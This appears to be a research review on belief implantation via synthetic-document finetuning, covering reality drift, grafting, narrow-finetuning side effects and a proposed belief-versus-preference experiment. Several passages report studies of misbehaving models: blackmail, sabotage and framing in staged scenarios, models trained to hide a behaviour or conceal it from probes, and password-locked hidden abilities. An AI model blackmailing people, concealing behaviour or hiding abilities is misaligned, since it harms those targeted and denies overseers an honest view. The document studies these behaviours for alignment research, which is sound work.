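Training on documents about one subject can affect a model's view of things those documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found an effect they call reality drift, in which models start to treat unrelated fictional things as real after SDF.

The researchers measure how well a model separates real entities from fictional ones by having it complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" and average the results over several wordings and system prompts. The test covers real entities, such as penicillin, famous fictional ones, such as the Millennium Falcon, and names the researchers made up, such as Tavoxidine. A model's separation score is its average probability of "real" for real entities minus the average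 for one of the other groups. If the average is 90% for real entities and 20% for made-up ones, the separation is 70 points.

The researchers trained models on documents about one of four hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 53%, up from 3%, though none of the behaviours is related to either. Evidently, SDF on one subject can weaken what a model learned in pretraining about unrelated fiction.

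Nutter and colleagues blame the usual order of training. Researchers generally apply SDF to a finished assistant, where it may interfere with what earlier training taught the model. Their alternative, called grafting, trains the update on the base model and then adds it to the assistant's weights:

θ_assistant + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_assistant − θ_base)

Here Δ is the change that SDF makes to the base model, and the last term is the change that turned the base model into an assistant. The result approximates a model that was trained on the documents first and then trained to be an assistant, but the assistant training doesn't have to be repeated.

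Averages over the four behaviours show how much this helps:

| Model | Real minus made-up | Real minus famous fiction | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 87.4 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, SDF on the assistant | 31.4 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 69.7 | 63.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 78.0 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SDF on the assistant | 22.6 | 50.3 | 41.6 |
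| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 66.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

Decisiveness measures how consistently a model chooses between pairs drawn from 500 items. It is the average of |2P − 1|, expressed as a percentage, where P is the probability of preferring one item to the other. A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always makes the same choice for each pair scores 100. Training meant to implant a belief also lowered Qwen's decisiveness from 65.3 to 33.4, which means that its average probability of choosing the favoured item fell from 83% to 67%.

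Belief in the entities from the documents was at least as strong in the grafted models as in the others, so grafting did not reduce the damage by failing to implant the claims. But the grafted models showed the intended behaviour less, especially Llama, which scored 42.5, compared with 74.6 for SDF on the assistant and 27.2 for the original model. With false facts like those used to demonstrate Negation Neglect, grafting on Qwen3-14B implanted the claims slightly less strongly (82 against 93) but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, it avoided only 37% of the drift.

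Grafting can't be used to test whether a belief would survive assistant training, because that training never acts on the edited weights. Nutter and colleagues therefore also midtrained a model and did the assistant training themselves. On several measures of coherence, the grafted model was closer to this model than the one with SDF applied to the assistant was.

Truth probes confirm that the distinction between real and invented things weakens. In the sentence test, made-up names came to look real, whereas in the probe results for Qwen, the main change was that real entities looked less real, with their average probability falling from 76% to 60%. Reality drift may therefore be more a general loss of precision about what exists than a set of new beliefs about Harry Potter.

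Later training can reverse some of the damage. In a second stage, the researchers trained the models to conceal their hidden behaviour. On Qwen, probes fitted to the original model had an AUROC of 0.84 before any edit, 0.65 after SDF on the assistant, and 0.75 after concealment training.

Ordinary checks for side effects can miss reality drift. Sutradhar and Roger ran the sentence test on Qwen3-8B and found that SDF on a single claim removed much of the separation between real and invented entities, while scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. Prompt-conditioned SDF preserved most of the separation, perhaps because the model learned to tie invented things to the prompt field instead of becoming more credulous in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a Llama 3 8B experiment in which truth-probe readings for unrelated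 beliefs stayed largely stable, so a test limited to such beliefs could miss the drift too.

### Mentioning the fact too often

Models trained only on synthetic documents tend to bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post Stewart Slocum co-wrote, reports that two colleagues examined the intermediate layers of such models with the logit lens and found words related to the false facts before anyone had asked a relevant question.

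*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* describes a way to detect how prominent a subject has become in a fine-tuned model. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The difference on the first few tokens alone reliably reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. If all the training text concerns one subject, a constant bias towards that subject lowers the loss. If unrelated text is mixed in from the start, the same bias makes the model worse at predicting that text, so training is less likely to produce it.

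Højmark and Scheurer often had the opposite problem. Their models could recall a claim when asked but did not use it in the tasks meant to show its effects. To make the claims more prominent, they dropped the marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each document, and in some experiments they also left out the ordinary web text. Writing documents closer to the test tasks helped too. Putting the test prompts before the documents worked best, but it badly damaged some models' ability to act as assistants.

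Through these choices, a developer can make a claim influence more of a model's behaviour, but at the risk of affecting conversations where it doesn't belong. When Nutter and colleagues added the marker to their training documents, models with SDF on the assistant gave made-up things an average 27.7% probability of being real, down from 58.8%. But the intended behaviour also fell, by 12.8 points.

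SDF also damages more basic skills. Højmark and Scheurer found that some models sometimes failed to end their responses and trailed off into random tokens or text resembling web pages. This happened in 2 to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. Adding stop tokens to the documents was not enough to fix this. Performance also declined on two benchmarks, one for following instructions and one for general knowledge.

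A model can also learn details from the documents that nobody meant to implant. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Højmark and Scheurer's synthetic data, because the model writing the documents kept reusing it. They reduced the repetition by listing names to avoid and supplying random ones.

### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

*Narrow finetuning is different* explains why training on a single subject may have effects that ordinary training doesn't. When all the training documents concern one false claim, the loss barely penalises mistakes about other subjects, such as treating Harry Potter as real. Narrow training also makes its subject far more prominent than a fact normally is, which could lead the model to use the claim where it would ignore an ordinary belief.

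The post also suggests that what a model learns this way is more fragile, meaning it carries over less well to new contexts and related tasks. A commenter offers some evidence from research on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a small test, the hidden behaviour was more fragile when researchers added it by fine-tuning than when they trained a model with it from scratch. The commenter guesses that the main experiments had therefore underestimated the number of examples needed to undo the behaviour by a factor of 2 to 10. If facts behave similarly, an implanted falsehood would be easier to remove than a mistake learned in pretraining, and developers who tested a correction method only on implanted falsehoods would overestimate how well it corrects pretraining mistakes.

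Commercial models are sometimes trained on narrow data too, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. Another commenter argues that all training after pretraining is narrow enough to cause these problems. A developer who adds a correction to a broad mixture of training text should see fewer of them. But few outside researchers can repeat the training of a commercial model, so most of what we know about implanted beliefs comes from narrow fine-tuning.

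## Experiments that compare beliefs with preferences

Most editing studies measure either beliefs or preferences, so they can't show which is harder to change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, covered both. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views, and separately used SDF to implant facts about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis.

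The political conversations had less effect on answers to questions further from their subject, but they also changed the models' behaviour on a task that measures gender bias. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but didn't change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour in tasks. The researchers suggest that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than implanting beliefs as facts does.

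### Confounds in the ICML study

The result seems to support the argument that beliefs resist change more than preferences do, but the two parts of the study differed in several other ways. For example, the training data presented preferences in conversations and facts in documents. An assistant usually receives its tasks in a chat format, so training in that format may affect its behavior on tasks more, whether it teaches preferences or facts.

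The training subjects also differed. People's politics and their views on gender are closely linked in ordinary text, so political training could be expected to affect a gender-bias task. It is less obvious which tasks should be affected when a model learns something about the gig economy. In the study, political effects were smaller on tasks less related to the training subject, so a fair comparison needs tasks that are equally related to both subjects.

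The study also mixed opinions with facts. It calls the political material both "stated beliefs" and "stated preferences", and a speaker who argues for lower taxes usually makes factual claims about what taxes do. The direct measure for the documents was sentiment, which is closer to an attitude than to a belief. A model could learn how many animals a typical factory farm holds without changing its tone when it writes about farming.

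Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts often affect how models behave in tasks, so the ICML result can't hold for all document training. The models in the ICML study may have learned the implanted facts but not used them. This happened in early runs for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which implanted beliefs about the coding conventions that various authorities prefer. The models stated these beliefs when asked but often didn't act on them in tasks. The researchers then made the facts more prominent, in the same way as Højmark and Scheurer.

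### The same format for facts and tastes

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, using the same format for preferences and factual beliefs. One set had 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative American who likes country songs. Another had 100 questions about food safety, with false, pseudoscientific answers.

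Both sets changed the models' answers on subjects far from music and food. On 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views, a judge model rated how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09, the music model 0.65 and the food model 0.63. Many of those prompts pushed towards extreme content, so the researchers also asked open questions such as "What do you think about [group]?" The food model gave extreme answers 69% of the time and the music model 51%, while the original model never did.

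False facts can therefore spread as widely as tastes when both come as conversations. But a developer wouldn't want an edit to spread this way, because claims about storing food don't imply extreme political views. The models more likely learned to imitate the type of speaker the answers suggested. A third set of answers helps separate the effect of the speaker from that of the facts. It kept the accurate food advice and changed only the tone, to that of a wellness magazine. On prompts that expressed dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. The score fell to 0.58 with the changed tone and to 0.10 with the false answers, so tone alone produced about a quarter of the fall seen with the false answers.

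Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, started from seemingly overwhelming evidence that style is easier to teach than facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another model matched the responses to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. They also fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its knowledge cutoff, but it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

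However, a tone takes about five bits of information to specify, by the researchers' estimate, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone tests also resembled the training conversations, whereas the fact tests asked questions about material the model had seen only in articles. Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately in nearly 4,000 further training runs. Facts about real things were no harder to teach than facts about a character the model should play. Questions and answers worked much better than articles, and categories were easier to teach than numbers.

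This is the best evidence so far that the apparent gap between beliefs and preferences comes from how researchers teach and test them, but it has limits. The training added information without having to override the model's existing beliefs, and overriding is where the argument implies there should be resistance. Many of the facts about characters, such as a park ranger's knowledge of hiking trails, aren't preferences. The datasets also contained only 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what Slocum and colleagues used per claim.

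### Anthropic's report on teaching values

The most detailed evidence on values comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in staged scenarios where they could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

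The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and didn't give in. Although these transcripts closely resembled the test, they reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. The researchers matched that result with only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

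Training on documents also worked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't mention such scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

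So documents can change what a model does in tasks, at least when they concern values and there are enough of them. The weak effect of the first demonstrations shows that an edit to a preference can be as shallow as an edit to a fact. A model can learn to decline in one kind of scenario without acquiring the general preference its developers wanted.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared formats by turning each document into a conversation in which the document's text answers a question. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and made up less about the constitution than models trained on the conversations, but the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. Zhao and colleagues found that conversations worked better for facts, possibly because they used far less text, so these results don't establish that one format is better in general.

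Still, the report doesn't compare beliefs with preferences, because it has no group of models that learned unrelated facts from equally good documents. The constitution also describes how Claude behaves, so a model that learns it acquires beliefs about Claude as well as values. Some of the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others what Claude tends to do, and others what Claude prefers. Even after training, models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model may know what the Assistant is supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

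The main studies together cover every combination of content and format:

| | Conversations | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | False food advice (Graham and colleagues), recent events (Zhao and colleagues) | Farming and gig work (*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*), 24 claims (Slocum and colleagues) |
| Tastes, views and values | Politics (*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*), music (Graham and colleagues), ethical advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | Claude's constitution (Kutasov and colleagues) |

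None of these experiments covers all four cells with comparable items, so differences between the cells could come from the models, the subjects or the amount of text.

### Why the scale can decide the result

Even with identical training, a comparison can mislead if the belief and the preference start at different strengths. Suppose training raises a model's probability of picking a new factual answer from 0.05 to 0.50, and the same amount of training raises its probability of picking a newly favoured option from 0.30 to 0.75. These numbers are invented, but similar ones could easily occur, because models give most false claims a low probability and often divide probability more evenly between options in matters of taste.

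Both probabilities rose by 45 points. In log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)), the belief changed by

ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.94

and the preference by

ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.95

A researcher could also measure the change as a share of the remaining distance to certainty. Training covered about 47% of that distance for the belief (0.45/0.95) and 64% for the preference (0.45/0.70).

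| Measure of change | Belief | Preference | Which changed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45 | 45 | Neither |
| Log-odds | 2.94 | 1.95 | Belief |
| Share of the distance to certainty | 47% | 64% | Preference |

Each measure leads to a different conclusion from the same data. Log-odds have the strongest theoretical justification, because evidence adds to them in Bayes' rule. But they aren't neutral either, because in the toy model of gradient descent, the same text changes an item's log-odds more when they start lower.

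Researchers could avoid choosing a scale by comparing beliefs and preferences that start at the same probability. If a belief rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and a preference rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the preference changed more on every scale that increases with probability. Researchers could then count how often the preference ends higher across such pairs.

### Building a matched test

A decisive test would use triplets, each with a falsehood, a correction and a preference on related subjects. In a triplet about baking, the falsehood could be that bakers use 450°F, the correction could be a bakery's true founding year, which the model had wrong, and the preference could be for liquorice cake over chocolate cake. Each item is a choice between two answers, so the model has to learn the same small amount of information for each. Before training, the model should pick the target answer about 10% of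 the time on each item.

To find such triplets, researchers would have to measure many candidates and keep those that match. Some would match only because of measurement error, so researchers should measure the chosen items again with new wordings before training. Items with equal probabilities can still differ in how firmly the model holds them, just as two people can both say 10% based on very different amounts of evidence. Researchers have no reason to correct for this difference, because it is part of the argument being tested.

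In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 records of where American public figures stand on political issues. These records could be used to pair facts with preferences on the same subject. For example, the fact that a certain senator supports a tax could be paired with a model's own inclination to argue for that tax.

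Cao and colleagues also tried to reverse these recorded stances by applying eight methods to the same items, including ROME, LoRA, DPO and changes to activations. The results were often superficial. After one ROME edit, Mistral 7B wrote that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then called this misleading and described her support for gun control. A matched test should include document training, conversations, preference tuning and at least one direct edit, so that the result doesn't depend on a single method.

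Every item should appear both in documents and in conversations, with the same number of tokens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used 24 descriptions of invented worlds with a shared structure, and about 4,600 documents for each. It avoided showing AI models that followed the convention in question, because the trained model could have copied their behaviour without using the belief. Documents about a preference can't fully avoid this problem, because they have to say what the assistant likes, which is itself a factual claim about the assistant. Conversations in which the assistant simply chooses liquorice cake don't make such a claim, which is another reason to use both formats.

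Researchers should also test each trained model on the other items in its triplet, because beliefs and preferences may not be separate inside a model. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that is linked both to its preferences and to its confidence in a task. The study used DPO to train 50 models to pick a certain word from four or five options. After training, the share of trials in which this direction responded most strongly to the favoured word rose from 21% to 36%. A model trained to favour liquorice cake might therefore also become more confident that the cake is popular. If that happens often, the experiment would be comparing two mixtures of belief and preference.

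The experiments need several model sizes because the argument includes a prediction about capability. Implanted beliefs also spread differently in the two Llama models in *What happens when you train models on false facts*, so a result from one size could easily be misleading.

### Setting confidence and measuring actions

Some items should have an intermediate target, such as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Researchers could mix texts that support each answer in these proportions, as Churina and colleagues did for facts. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) did something similar for values, using eleven mixtures and training with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. In its political party tests, the measured strength of Llama 3.1 8B's preferences averaged 35.5 on questions that the training covered and 18.8 on questions that it didn't, so a mixture that produces the right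 strength on covered questions may not do so on others.

Bets can show whether a belief has reached its target probability. A bet that wins w points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(1 + w). Suppose researchers offer four bets on the 450°F claim, which win 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 points. The thresholds are 9%, 33%, 67% and 91%. A model that gives the claim a probability of 20% should take only the first bet, one at 50% should take the first two, and one at 80% should take the first three. Since models often don't follow this rule well, the researchers should also offer the same bets on ordinary claims that the model holds with similar confidence, for comparison.

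This test has no exact equivalent for preferences, because a model that chooses liquorice cake half the time may just be indifferent. Researchers can only check whether the model chooses each option as often in new situations as it was trained to, and whether it accepts a higher price or a longer wait to get what it favours.

The experiments must include tasks as well as answers and bets. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that other models could shift GPT-5's stated beliefs in 72.7% of cases by presenting relevant information and in 65.7% by appealing to empathy. In the commercial models it tested, changes in behaviour hardly depended on the technique. Those shifts came from conversation rather than training, but they show that a ranking based on answers may not hold for actions. For the baking triplet, the model could write code for an oven, fill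 in a form about the bakery's history and plan a menu. None of these tasks should mention the trained item.

The tests must also not overlap with the training data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes one way to check this, which is to measure how similar each test situation is to the nearest training situation, then repeat the analysis without the closest matches. Researchers running a matched test should do the same, and should hold out some tasks until they have fixed their training recipe. Otherwise they might unknowingly choose a recipe that favours either beliefs or preferences.

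### A further round of training

How long an edit lasts is a separate question from how much training it takes. If a belief reaches 0.40 and a preference reaches 0.60, the belief may disappear sooner simply because the edit was weaker. To compare how long the edits last, the researchers should train each item until it reaches 0.80, record how much training that took, and then give all the models the same further training.

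Some of this training should be unrelated to the items, and some should reward results that depend on the implanted claim, for instance through simulated baking in which cakes burn at 450°F. If only the related training restores the old belief, failed predictions are correcting the implanted claim. The cause is more likely the influence of pretraining if unrelated training restores the old belief just as fast. The researchers should also check what the models learn during this training, since Jose and Stastny found that a model can pass tests of belief in an implanted idea without that idea guiding its later learning.

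### How many claims are enough

A study can easily look more precise than it is if it treats answers about the same claim as independent. Suppose researchers implant 24 claims, ask 500 questions about each and find an average belief rate of 50%. Treating the 12,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. But answers about the same claim tend to agree, and some claims are much easier to implant than others. If belief rates vary between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for claims in general is 20/√24, or about 4 points, and asking more questions about each claim would hardly reduce it.

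The claim should therefore be the unit of analysis, with a separate training run for each. Sutradhar and Roger's method would be much cheaper because it needs only one run for many claims, but all the results would then depend on the same trained weights. If the gap between a preference and its matched falsehood has a standard deviation of 25 points, about 50 triplets would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points at the 5% significance level. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 to generate documents for one claim. At that price, documents for the 150 items in those triplets would cost about $12,000, before training.

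### What each side predicts

The view that beliefs resist change more makes different predictions from the view that format, subject and starting strength explain the apparent gap:

| Measurement | If beliefs resist more | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, same start | The preference ends higher in most triplets, in both formats | Neither usually ends higher, or the result depends on the format |
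| Effect on tasks, for equal changes in answers | Smaller for beliefs | About the same for both |
| Unrelated training after both reach 0.80 | The old belief returns first | Both fade equally, or the old preference returns first |
| Larger models | The gap grows | The gap stays the same or shrinks |

With 50 triplets, chance alone would produce a split of 33 to 17 or wider about 3% of the time. If preferences ended higher that often in both documents and conversations, and with several methods, it would be hard to attribute the result to the format. A nearly even split would count against the argument only if the study were large enough to rule out a meaningful gap.

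The corrections would show which of the argument's premises are wrong. If the corrections take as much training as the matched falsehoods and last no longer, the premises about failed predictions and fresh reasoning are doubtful, but pretraining could still make both kinds of belief hard to change.

The measurements may also conflict. Beliefs might need more training to change than preferences but last longer once changed, for example because many related facts then support the new belief. That would count against the prediction that old beliefs return first, and a developer would have to decide whether the amount of training an edit needs or its durability matters more.
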